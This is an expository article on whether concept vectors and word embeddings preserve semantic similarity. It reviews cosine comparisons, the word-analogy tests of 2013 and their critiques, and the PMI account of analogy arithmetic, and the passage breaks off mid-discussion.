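# Do concept vectors preserve semantic similarity? Cosine comparisons and word-analogy arithmetic

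## What it means for concept vectors to preserve similarity

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, such as programs that recognise images or continue text. They often use concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal space that stand for human concepts such as "dog", "striped" or "leg". A researcher can use the direction for "striped" to check whether the network holds any information about stripes, and how strongly its answer "zebra" depends on them. Researchers can also compare the directions for different concepts. Most people would expect "dog" to lie closer to "cat" than to "car".

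The expectation that similar concepts have similar vectors has practical uses, such as checking a network for faults. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) compared concept vectors for body parts in three image networks. The motivation was automated driving, because a trustworthy pedestrian detector should presumably treat legs as similar to arms. If the expectation is sound, an odd pattern of similarities points to a fault in the network. If it isn't, the pattern may be uninformative, whether it looks odd or sensible.

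### The spaces and the vectors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, its activations. For an input x, a layer with m units outputs a vector f(x) with m entries, and the space of these vectors is the layer's latent space. A layer with two units might turn a photograph of a zebra into (3, 1) and one of a brown horse into (1, 1).

To find a concept vector in that space, a researcher collects a probe dataset with examples that show the concept and a negative set of examples that don't. The researcher runs both through the network, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's boundary is flat and consists of the points h where v · h = t for some threshold t. The concept vector is v, which is perpendicular, or "normal", to the boundary. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017)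 called such a vector a concept activation vector, or CAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose the activations for striped photographs land around (3, 1) and those for all others around (1, 1). The natural boundary is then the line where the first coordinate equals 2, and the concept vector for "striped" is (1, 0).

Word embeddings are an older idea. Each is a vector for a word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears in text. Several well-known methods amount to factoring a large table X, with a row for each context and a column for each word, whose entries reflect how often the two occur together. These methods fit a vector u for each context and a vector v for each word so that each entry of X is approximately u · v. If the context "throne" has the vector (1, 0), "king" has (3, 0) and "man" has (1, 0), the fitted entries in the "throne" row are 3 for "king"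 and 1 for "man".

In either kind of space, the usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Doubling the length of either vector does not change it. This suits concept vectors, because the normal of a boundary has a direction but no natural length.

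### The criterion and the evidence behind it

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) require the mapping between latent space and meanings to preserve at least a similarity measure, so that "cat" and "dog" get similar encodings and "car" a relatively distant one. They took this requirement from word embeddings. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty methods for linking concepts to latent spaces, Schwalbe (2022) asks "whether semantically similar concepts are assigned to similar latent space representations".

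The review also gives reasons to think that the answer is yes. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in 2013 that arithmetic on word embeddings answers analogy questions. For example, king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. According to Schwalbe, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) and the TCAV paper by Kim and colleagues later showed that the same holds for concept vectors in image networks.

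The evidence on whether concept vectors preserve similarity is of different kinds. The king and queen example concerns a relation between pairs of words, not the similarity between two words. Fong and Vedaldi listed the nearest neighbours of a few concepts, tried some analogy arithmetic, and compared whole sets of cosines with outside standards. Kim and colleagues noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, "often yield CAVs that are far from orthogonal". They called this natural and expected, and used it to motivate a variant of their method that contrasts two related concepts directly. Finding a cosine well above zero between two hair colours is a much weaker result than showing that latent space faithfully represents how similar concepts are in meaning.

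### Four claims of different strength

"Preserves similarity" can stand for at least four claims:

1. Near neighbours are related. The vectors closest to "dog" belong to concepts that have something to do with dogs.
2. The order of similarities is kept. If dog and cat are more alike than dog and car, their vectors have the higher cosine, and the same goes for any two pairs of concepts.
3. Distances are kept up to scale. If "car" is eight times as far from "dog" as "cat" is, the same ratio holds in latent space.
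4. Relations are kept as equal offsets. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" equals the difference between those for "woman" and "man".

Researchers mostly check near neighbours by eye. They print the five closest concepts and judge whether the list makes sense. This test is lenient because a reader can find some link between many pairs of concepts once they see them together, and it covers only a small fraction of all pairs.

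Researchers can check the order with a similarity matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs in a set of concepts. The technique is standard in neuroscience. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes it for patterns of brain activity, using dissimilarities instead, which makes no substantive difference. The researcher fills in one table from the brain or the network and a second from another source, such as people's judgments, then correlates the two entry by entry. Because this compares only the tables, the researcher doesn't have to match neurons to units in a model, and can even compare cosines with a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings, which contains no vectors.

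Spearman's rank correlation is the usual choice when there is no reason to expect a linear relation between the two tables. It replaces each entry by its rank and correlates the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the order agrees perfectly, whatever the gaps between entries. If the cosines for dog–cat, dog–car and cat–car are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and people rate the same pairs 9, 2 and 1 out of 10, the rank correlation is 1, but the relative distances differ. Subtracting the cosines from 1 and the ratings from 10 gives distances in which "car" is 3.5 times as far from "dog" as "cat" is in latent space (0.7 against 0.2), and 8 times as far in the ratings (8 against 1).

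With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, but pairs that share a concept are not independent, and treating them as independent makes a weak correlation look far too certain. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the common remedy, which is to shuffle the labels many times, recompute the correlation each time, and count how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high as the real ones. Fong and Vedaldi summed the squared differences between two matrices, which is stricter than rank correlation because it penalises any difference in the values, even where the order is the same.

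A representation can place similar things close together and still get the overall order of similarity wrong. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) showed people and image networks three pictures at a time and had them pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds a third of the time. They compared the networks' representations of single images, not concept vectors, but the geometry works the same way. When the choice depended on a category boundary, image classifiers and networks trained on images with text agreed with people in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, agreement across the networks fell to between 36 and 57 per cent, while people agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants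 and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Most of the networks also did poorly on fine distinctions within a single category, at 46 to 58 per cent, so even the local order was only roughly right.

### Similar or merely related

All of these checks except the one on offsets need a reference similarity, an outside standard of which concepts are alike. "Alike" can mean either similar or related, a distinction that *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates with cups. A cup and a mug are similar because they share a shape and a function. A cup and coffee are related (psychologists often say "associated") because they frequently occur together, though one is a solid object and the other a drink. Likewise, a car is similar to a bike and related to petrol.

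Some standard resources capture similarity and others capture relatedness. WordNet, a hand-built database of English, arranges word meanings in a hierarchy of kinds, and scores based on closeness in that hierarchy approximate similarity. The University of South Florida's free association norms capture relatedness. Participants received a cue word and gave the first related word that came to mind, and the strength of each link is the share of participants who gave that answer.

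Human ratings can measure either similarity or association, depending on the instructions. Raters for WordSim-353, long the most popular set, were asked to score "similarity" but told that the top score meant "VERY closely related", so coffee and cup score higher than car and train. Hill and colleagues found the same fault in MEN, another popular set, and built SimLex-999 to avoid it. They paid 500 native speakers to rate similarity rather than association.

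Similarity and association are easy to confuse in an experiment because they overlap a good deal. Across all the word pairs in the free association norms, Hill and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.65 between strength of association and a WordNet similarity score. Vectors that captured only association would therefore agree fairly well with WordNet. Pairs on which the two measures disagree, such as refrigerator and food, sheriff and police, or lung and disease, are a better test of whether vectors capture similarity. More than a tenth of the associated pairs had a WordNet score below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word embeddings and other text-based models of the time did poorly on such pairs, and every model in the study captured association better than similarity.

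The same problem arises in image networks. Fong and Vedaldi trained concept vectors for one such network in two ways. The two nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when they trained the vectors to outline dogs in a picture, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they trained them only to tell whether a picture contains a dog. A dog is not similar to a paw, though both lists look sensible. The second list has a simpler explanation, which is that most photographs of dogs also show muzzles and paws.

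### Stretching an axis

The remaining difficulty is the step from analogies to similarity, the first link in the review's chain. A made-up embedding with two dimensions shows why the step fails. Let the first coordinate stand for rank and the second for gender, with man at (1, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (3, 0) and queen at (3, 1). Then king minus man plus woman is

(3, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1),

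which is exactly queen. Now stretch the second axis by a factor of 5. Man and king stay where they are, woman moves to (1, 5) and queen to (3, 5). The sum becomes (3, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 5) = (3, 5), which is again exactly queen. The cosines, however, have changed:

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man, king | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| king, queen | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| man, queen | 0.95 | 0.51 |
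| woman, queen | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| man, woman | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| woman, king | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Before the stretch, queen's nearest neighbours are king and man, which tie because they point in the same direction and differ only in length. Afterwards, queen's nearest neighbour is woman, by a wide margin. The rank correlation between the two columns is still 0.82, so the nearest neighbour can change even when the correlation is fairly high.

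Any linear map A keeps equal offsets equal, because A(b − a + c) = Ab − Aa + Ac. But it preserves all cosines only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, because the inner product of x and y after mapping is xᵀAᵀAy. This limits A to rotations and reflections, combined with a uniform change of scale.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that several standard training methods don't rule out such a stretch. Latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe all fit the text using only the products u · v of context vectors and word vectors. In the toy example, if the context "she" has the vector (0, 1), its product with queen is 1. Stretching the words' second axis by a factor of 5 and shrinking the contexts' second axis by the same factor gives (0, 0.2) · (3, 5), which is also 1. Both versions fit the text equally well,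 so the fit gives no reason to prefer the one in which queen is closer to king. For an embedding with d dimensions, Carrington and colleagues count d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to alter the geometry like this without altering the fit, which is 45,149 ways for 300 dimensions.

The cosines of a trained embedding may well still track meaning, since training produces one particular solution among the many possible ones. A penalty on the size of the vectors can also limit the possible solutions to rotations and reflections of one another, which all have the same cosines. But showing that the cosines track meaning requires measuring them. Scores on analogy tests are a poor substitute, and stretching the embedding can change them. Stretching keeps exactly equal offsets equal, but offsets in real embeddings are only roughly equal, and the tests pick the nearest word by cosine.

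Preserving cosines doesn't guarantee that analogy arithmetic is preserved, either. Scaling each of the four original vectors to length 1, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their concept vectors before comparing them, leaves every cosine unchanged. But man and king are now both (1, 0), so king minus man is zero, and king minus man plus woman is just woman.

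## King minus man plus woman: the word-analogy tests

The claim that offsets in real embeddings are nearly equal is based on two 2013 papers that report tests of analogy arithmetic on thousands of questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c, so "man is to woman as king is to what?" should give "queen".

### The experiments of 2013

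Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from a recurrent language model, a neural network that processes text word by word and predicts the next word. While learning to do this, the network also learns a vector for every word in its vocabulary. It is not trained on analogies. This model was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

Their 8,000 questions tested only grammar, using forms of adjectives (good is to best as smart is to smartest), nouns (dog is to dog's as cat is to cat's) and verbs (work is to worked as accept is to accepted). The largest vectors, with 1,600 entries each, gave the right answer 39.6 per cent of the time. They scored 62.2 per cent on verbs, 29.2 per cent on nouns and 23.9 per cent on adjectives. Vectors from latent semantic analysis of the same text scored at most 16.5 per cent overall. A random guess from the vocabulary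 would be right far less than one per cent of the time.

For relations of meaning, they used a public test from 2012 in which the program gets a few example pairs, such as king:crown and police:badge, and ranks other pairs, such as wife:ring, by how well they fit the same relation. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, learned from the original authors that they had used a different rule here. They compared the directions of the two offsets, cos(b − a, d − c), where d is the fourth word, instead of looking for a word near b − a + c. This second test gives graded scores, but for the similarity between two relations rather than between two words.

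In the second paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) introduced word2vec. They removed the network's hidden layer, which required a lot of computation, so that they could learn vectors from billions of words. They proposed two models. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the vectors around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. They trained on about six billion words of Google News.

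They also wrote a bigger test, now usually called the Google set, with 8,869 questions they classed as semantic and 10,675 as syntactic. They listed word pairs by hand for fourteen relations and combined the pairs into questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so synonyms are marked wrong. The search also skips the three words in the question, which turned out to matter a great deal.

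With the same training text and 640 entries per vector, the recurrent network's vectors answered 9 per cent of the semantic questions and 36 per cent of the syntactic ones, while skip-gram's answered 55 and 59 per cent. The best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 entries and all six billion words, reached 66.1 and 65.1 per cent. Given copper and Cu as an example, the vectors correctly matched zinc with Zn and gold with Au, but matched uranium with plutonium. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, which suggests that each offset is a noisy version of something the pairs share.

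Mikolov and colleagues call this a "word similarity task", but it includes no ratings of how similar two words are and doesn't check whether "dog" has a higher cosine with "cat" than with "car". A right answer means that the expected word was closer to one point in the space than any other word in the vocabulary. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether relations are equal offsets, not about whether cosines preserve the order of similarities.

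### A sum of three cosines

Even as a test of offsets, the scoring rule has an odd property, which Levy and Goldberg brought out with a line of algebra. The 2013 experiments scaled all word vectors to length 1. For a candidate x of length 1,

cos(x, b − a + c) = (x · b − x · a + x · c) / |b − a + c|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the winner is the x that maximises

x · b − x · a + x · c

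Each of these products is a cosine, so the rule gives high scores to words that are similar to b and c but not to a. "Queen" can score highest because it is similar to both "woman" and "king", even if the offset from "king" to "queen" is not parallel to the offset from "man" to "woman".

A word can even win by being close to only one of the two words being added. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" They tried it with word2vec vectors and with explicit vectors, which have one entry for each context and record how strongly the word is associated with it. In the explicit vectors, Mosul beats the correct answer, Iraq. Mosul's cosine with Baghdad is 0.244, and its cosines with England and London are both 0.031 and cancel out, so its score is 0.244. Iraq's cosines are 0.206 with Baghdad, 0.049 with England and 0.038 with London, so its score is 0.206 + 0.049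 − 0.038 = 0.217.

Mosul gets the highest score, although it is a city. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since Iraq and England are both countries, but the cosines with England are tiny, so the larger cosines with Baghdad determine the result. The word2vec vectors gave the same wrong answer.

Levy and Goldberg's remedy was to multiply instead of add, and choose the x that maximises

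cos(x, b) · cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Because word2vec cosines can be negative, they first mapped each cosine s to (s + 1)/2. Multiplying gives small cosines more influence, and Iraq now scores higher than Mosul in the explicit vectors (0.259 against 0.236). Over the whole Google set, the change raised accuracy from 62.7 to 66.7 per cent for the word2vec vectors and from 45.1 to 68.2 per cent for the explicit vectors. The regularities therefore do not depend on a neural network, and a large part of the explanation must lie in the word statistics.

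The average hides large differences between relations. These are Levy and Goldberg's results for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, with the multiplicative rule:

| Relation | Example | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens : Greece | 91 |
| Nationality adjectives | Albania : Albanian | 89 |
| Comparatives | great : greater | 86 |
| Capitals worldwide | Abuja : Nigeria | 78 |
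| Family and gender | boy : girl | 76 |
| Plural nouns | banana : bananas | 72 |
| Plural verbs | work : works | 71 |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 66 |
| Present participles | think : thinking | 63 |
| US cities and states | Chicago : Illinois | 57 |
| Superlatives | easy : easiest | 57 |
| Opposites by prefix | possibly : impossibly | 37 |
| Adjectives to adverbs | apparent : apparently | 24 |
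| Currencies | Angola : kwanza | 15 |

Difficulty varies within both the grammar questions and the world-knowledge questions. For example, accuracy is near its highest on countries' capitals and at its lowest on their currencies.

Another way of writing the sum shows how much of a score comes from the offsets. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score of the correct answer d into three parts:

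d · (b − a + c) = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c

The part c · d measures how close king and queen are. The part (b − a) · (d − c) measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The last part doesn't involve d, so it is the same for every candidate and can't affect which one is chosen. When Fournier and colleagues computed the parts for the Google News vectors, c · d was the largest, and the agreement between offsets was positive but almost always smaller.

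### Answering without the offset

If the analogy rule often succeeds because c and d are already close, a program should be able to answer many questions without the offset. Linzen (2016) tested this in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, using the Google set and skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. The full rule was right 60 per cent of the time. A baseline that ignored a and returned the word closest to b + c was right about 31 per cent of the time, and one that returned the nearest neighbour of c was right about 24 per cent of the time.

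Plurals were the most extreme case. The nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the right answer in 70 per cent of questions, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer in 45 per cent. A high score on plurals therefore mostly means that "bananas" lies near "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the offset contributed substantially to accuracy there. Overall, the better baseline achieved roughly half the accuracy of the full rule.

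Linzen also ran every question backwards. If Athens and Greece differ by a consistent offset, reversing the question only flips its sign, so accuracy should stay about the same. It fell by 11 points on average. Accuracy on US cities dropped from 69 to 17 per cent, which is not so surprising because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. But accuracy on capitals of well-known countries also dropped, from 90 to 53 per cent, even though each of those countries has a single capital. Across relations, the changes correlated with those of the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), which suggests that the crowding of words around c and d caused them.

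Accounting for these baselines can reverse a comparison between embeddings. Linzen trained three sets of vectors that differed in how many neighbouring words counted as context. The set with the narrowest window, two words on either side, scored lowest with the full rule, at 53 per cent. But both baselines scored only 11 or 12 per cent on that set, so it gave the strongest evidence of consistent offsets.

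### Allowing "king" as an answer

Scores on word-analogy tests depend heavily on a rule that excludes the question words from the possible answers, even though nobody would answer "king" to "man is to woman as king is to what?" When Linzen removed the rule, the word nearest to b − a + c was c ("king" in this example) in 93 per cent of cases and b ("woman") in another 5 per cent, so at most 2 per cent of the answers were right.

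The size of the effect depends on the vectors. With the Google News vectors, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that accuracy on the Google set dropped from 74 to 21 per cent. Accuracy with Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule fell less, from 75 to 47 per cent. In Nissim and colleagues' example of a typical result, man is to king as woman is to king.

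Nissim and colleagues were mainly concerned with social bias. Researchers had cited analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof that embeddings contain stereotypes. But the usual code can't answer "doctor", because it excludes the words in the question. When Nissim and colleagues allowed those words, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gave "doctor" instead of "gynecologist", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". They accept on other evidence that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using these analogies as proof.

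The algebra explains why c wins so often. With vectors of length 1, c scores 1 plus the last part of Fournier and colleagues' sum, since its closeness to itself is 1 and its offset from itself is zero. The correct answer d therefore beats c only if

(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − c · d

The squared length of d − c is 2(1 − c · d). If the two offsets are equally long and the angle between them is θ, the left side is 2(1 − c · d) cos θ. The condition then reduces to cos θ > 1/2, which means the offsets must be less than 60 degrees apart.

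Most real offsets are much further apart. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.3 between offsets for inflections, such as plurals and verb endings, and lower values for every other type of relation. Researchers also disagree about why the sum stays near c. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offset is usually too small to move the sum away. Fournier and colleagues replied that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Their account fits the algebra behind the 60-degree condition better, because when offsets are equally long, the length cancels out and only the angle between them matters.

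The correct answer can still be close to the result of the arithmetic when a question word is closer. Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe vectors on a harder set of questions and found that accuracy fell from 26.1 to 6.0 per cent when they allowed question words as answers. But the right word was still among the top three candidates in 34.0 per cent of cases, close to the 38.8 per cent under the usual rule, which excludes question words. Often it ranked just behind the question words, so the arithmetic had found the right region, but the answer came first only once those words were excluded.

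### Where analogies fail

The harder questions came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) presented in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. The Google set leans heavily on a few relations, with more than 4,500 questions on capitals worldwide and only 506 on gender. BATS has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, divided equally among four types. The accuracy of the GloVe vectors in Rogers and colleagues' test varied greatly by type:

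- Inflections (student : students, follow : followed): 59.5 per cent
- Encyclopedic relations (Athens : Greece, dog : bark, blood : red): 26.3 per cent
- Lexicographic relations, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes (sofa : couch, clean : dirty, car : engine): 10.2 per cent
- Derivations (bake : baker, home : homeless, create : recreate): 8.2 per cent

Rogers and colleagues attribute much of the variation in accuracy to the distance between c and the correct answer. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent when the cosine between the two was between 0.8 and 0.9, 12.1 per cent when it was between 0.3 and 0.4, and 1.3 per cent when it was below 0.1. Word2vec vectors showed the same pattern. Inflected forms of a word appear in similar contexts, so their vectors end up close together. The vectors for "happy" and "happiness" often don't, because the two words have different grammatical roles.

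The example pair also affects the answer, so distance alone can't explain the results. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten different example pairs, such as tell:retell and adjust:readjust. The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, but only apply:reapply led to the right answer. Most of the others gave "marries" or "marrying", and acquire:reacquire gave "fiancée". Even for a regular prefix like "re-", the offsets differ enough between pairs to change the result.

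Some relations in BATS could not have a common offset in any sensible embedding. Synonymy is one example, because it holds in both directions. If couch = sofa + o for some fixed offset o, then sofa = couch + o as well. Adding the two equations gives o = 0, so the two words would need identical vectors. Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. If peach + o = fruit and plum + o = fruit, then peach and plum have the same vector. An embedding with perfect offsets for such relations would give every fruit the same vector, so it could not show which fruits are more similar to each other.

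Synonyms also show that the analogy score can be a poor measure of similarity. An embedding could place every pair of synonyms, the most similar words in the language, side by side and still get the analogy questions wrong. The score rewards closeness between c and d, but much of that is closeness between a word and its plural, or between Athens and Greece, which are related rather than similar.

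A failed analogy doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues also tried LRCos, which trains a classifier on many examples of the target category and then picks a word that is both close to c and likely to belong to the category. For king and queen, it looks for a word that is close to "king" and belongs with "woman", "sister" and "wife". LRCos got 44.3 per cent of BATS right, against 26.1 for the offset rule, and allowing the words in the question as answers made almost no difference. The comparison isn't fair, because LRCos gets much more information about the relation than one example pair provides. But its success shows that the vectors often contain a relation in a form that a single subtraction misses.

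### Measuring the offsets directly

Another method is to compare only the directions of the offsets. Levy and Goldberg tried this by choosing the x for which x − c was most nearly parallel to b − a. Accuracy on the Google set was 14.5 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for the usual rule. They explain that many words lie in roughly the right direction from "king", including feminine words that have nothing to do with royalty. But in the ranking test, where the candidate pairs are given and are already related, direction alone did better than the usual rule, at 44.8 against 38.5 per cent.

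Picking out the right word among 190,000 is a harsh standard. A low average cosine between offsets could still be meaningful if unrelated offsets have cosines near zero. For a baseline, Fournier and colleagues kept the words of each relation but shuffled the pairs, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Paris. If the vectors capture which capital belongs to which country, the true offsets should be more parallel than the shuffled ones.

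From this they defined a pairing consistency score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than a randomly chosen cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Their results for the Google News word2vec vectors on BATS were:

| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
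| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four scores are above chance, which partly answers the critics. The offsets do contain regularities, though the analogy test is a bad way to find them. The regularity is strong for inflections, and derivations are more regular than their very low analogy scores suggest.

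The results in the same table are much weaker for relations of meaning. Encyclopedic offsets have an average cosine of 0.198, but the average is still 0.170 when the words are paired wrongly. This is likely because country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. The vectors would then distinguish countries from capitals without recording that Paris goes with France. Pairs with one word from one relation and the other from a different encyclopedic relation had an even higher average, 0.260. Since each score averages ten relations, a few of them, perhaps including capitals, could be much more regular than the figure of 0.559 implies.

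The analogy score and pairing consistency, which measures how regular the offsets are, can also rank embeddings in opposite orders. Numberbatch, which is built from a database of general knowledge as well as text, scored 36.0 per cent on the inflection questions under the usual rule, against 68.6 per cent for word2vec. But its pairing consistency for inflections was 0.924, the highest of the six embeddings tested.

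Fournier and colleagues compare only the directions of offsets, but a parallelogram also requires opposite sides to have equal length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) explicitly adopts this looser picture. It notes that man, woman, king and queen are a special case because both pairs of opposite sides represent a relation, one pair gender and the other royalty. With run, running, scream and screaming, only one pair of opposite sides represents a relation.

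A shared direction can be useful even when single offsets are noisy. Fournier and colleagues show that if the average cosine between pairs of N offsets is r, the average cosine between an offset and the mean direction is √(1/N + r(N − 1)/N). For fifty offsets with r = 0.295, this is about 0.56, though part of the gain is automatic, because fifty offsets with no common direction would still give 0.14. The formula helps explain why averaging ten examples improved the 2013 results.

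Good results with an averaged offset don't establish that the relation is an offset. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, computed the mean offset for each relation in the Google set and used it to map the first word of every pair to the second, with 78.2 per cent accuracy on average. Replacing each offset with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the whole space, gave 76.1 per cent, and an unrestricted linear map gave 79.8 per cent. The difference was larger on currencies, where the mean offset gave 26.7 per cent and the linear map 46.7 per cent. Ethayarajh fitted both kinds of matrix to imitate the offset on randomly chosen words, so they were not discovered independently of it. But the comparison shows that quite different geometric descriptions of "is the capital of" or "is the feminine of" can fit the same data.

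### The parallelogram in human analogies

In 1973, forty years before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve an analogy by finding the point, b − a + c, that completes a parallelogram with a, b and c, and choosing the option nearest to it. They tested the idea with animal names, in a space that earlier research had derived from people's judgments of how similar the animals are. Participants ranked four possible answers, and tended to rank an option higher the closer it was to that point.

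Rumelhart and Abrahamson started from a space built to reflect similarity and tested whether analogies follow from it. Their result doesn't support the reverse argument, that concept vectors preserve similarity because analogy arithmetic works. Their participants also chose among four options, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, re-examined the model using word embeddings and a large set of human judgments about how similar two relations are. Some relations fitted the model better than others. They also found evidence of a problem that comes from the geometry, so better vectors could not fix it. If the mismatch between two word pairs is the distance between their offsets, |(b − a) − (d − c)|, swapping the pairs cannot change it. The triangle inequality must also hold, so if one pair closely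 matches a second and the second closely matches a third, the first and third can't be very different.

Human judgments can violate either constraint. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people may agree more readily that a is like b than that b is like a. Chen and colleagues' results on analogies parallel such findings on similarity. A symmetric measure such as cosine can at best match an average of people's judgments in the two directions.

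Peterson, Chen and Griffiths extended the work in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). They write that modern word embeddings do "an impressive job of capturing semantic similarity at scale", but conclude that the parallelogram model alone can't account for how people form even the simplest analogies. On their evidence, embeddings capture similarity better than they capture the analogies that researchers have cited as a sign of it.

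## Why word co-occurrence produces analogy arithmetic

Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors also solved many analogies, so the rough parallelogram formed by man, woman, king and queen must come largely from the co-occurrence counts. Several theories explain how, differing mainly in what they assume about the text.

### From counts to vectors

All of them build on pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

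PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Here p(c | w) is the share of c among the words that appear near w. If "throne" makes up 16 of every 10,000 words near "queen" but 1 of every 10,000 words in the whole text, the PMI is log 16, or 4 in base 2. A PMI of zero means the two words occur together as often as chance predicts.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), derived the connection between word2vec's skip-gram model and PMI. Training usually mixes each real word-context pair with k fake pairs that have randomly drawn contexts. It adjusts the word vector v and the context vector u so that 1/(1 + e^(−v·u)) matches the probability that the pair is real.

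Suppose k is 5, and the pair queen–throne turns up 80 times among the real pairs and 25 times among the fake ones. The best estimate of the probability is 80/105, and the formula gives that value when v · u = log(80/25). Since there are five fake pairs for every real one, chance alone would have produced 5 real pairs, so the PMI is log(80/5) = log 16. The product v · u is therefore log 16 − log 5. In general,

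v · u = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec factorises a table of PMI values, all shifted by the same constant. The factorisation is exact only if the vectors have enough entries for every product to vary independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and word vectors usually have a few hundred entries, so in practice the factorisation is approximate. Training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Many pairs never occur in the text, so their PMI is minus infinity, which no vectors can match.

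### Equal ratios make a parallelogram

Leave the compression aside for now and represent each word by its whole row of PMI values, with one entry per context. The offset from "man" to "king" then has the entries

PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | man) ]

because p(c) cancels, as does the constant log k. The offset from "woman" to "queen" is the same vector if, for every context c,

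p(c | king) / p(c | man) = p(c | queen) / p(c | woman)

This means that replacing "man" with "king" multiplies the frequency of each nearby word by the same factor as replacing "woman" with "queen". Here are some invented counts that meet the condition, per 10,000 nearby words:

| Context | All text | man | king | woman | queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| throne | 1 | 2 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
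| dress | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| kitchen | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

Going from "man" to "king" multiplies the three counts by 16, 1/2 and 1/4, and so does going from "woman" to "queen". To get the PMI values, divide each count by the one for all text and take the logarithm to base 2. This gives man = (1, 0, 0), king = (5, −1, −2), woman = (0, 2, 1) and queen = (4, 1, −1), so that king minus man plus woman is

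(5, −1, −2) − (1, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 1) = (4, 1, −1),

which is exactly queen. The same sum on the raw counts gives (31, 14, 10) instead of (16, 8, 4). The logarithm is what turns equal ratios into equal differences.

The cosines in this example are odd. Queen has a cosine of 0.90 with king but only 0.11 with woman, and the vectors for man and woman are at right angles. The ratio condition doesn't rule out such values.

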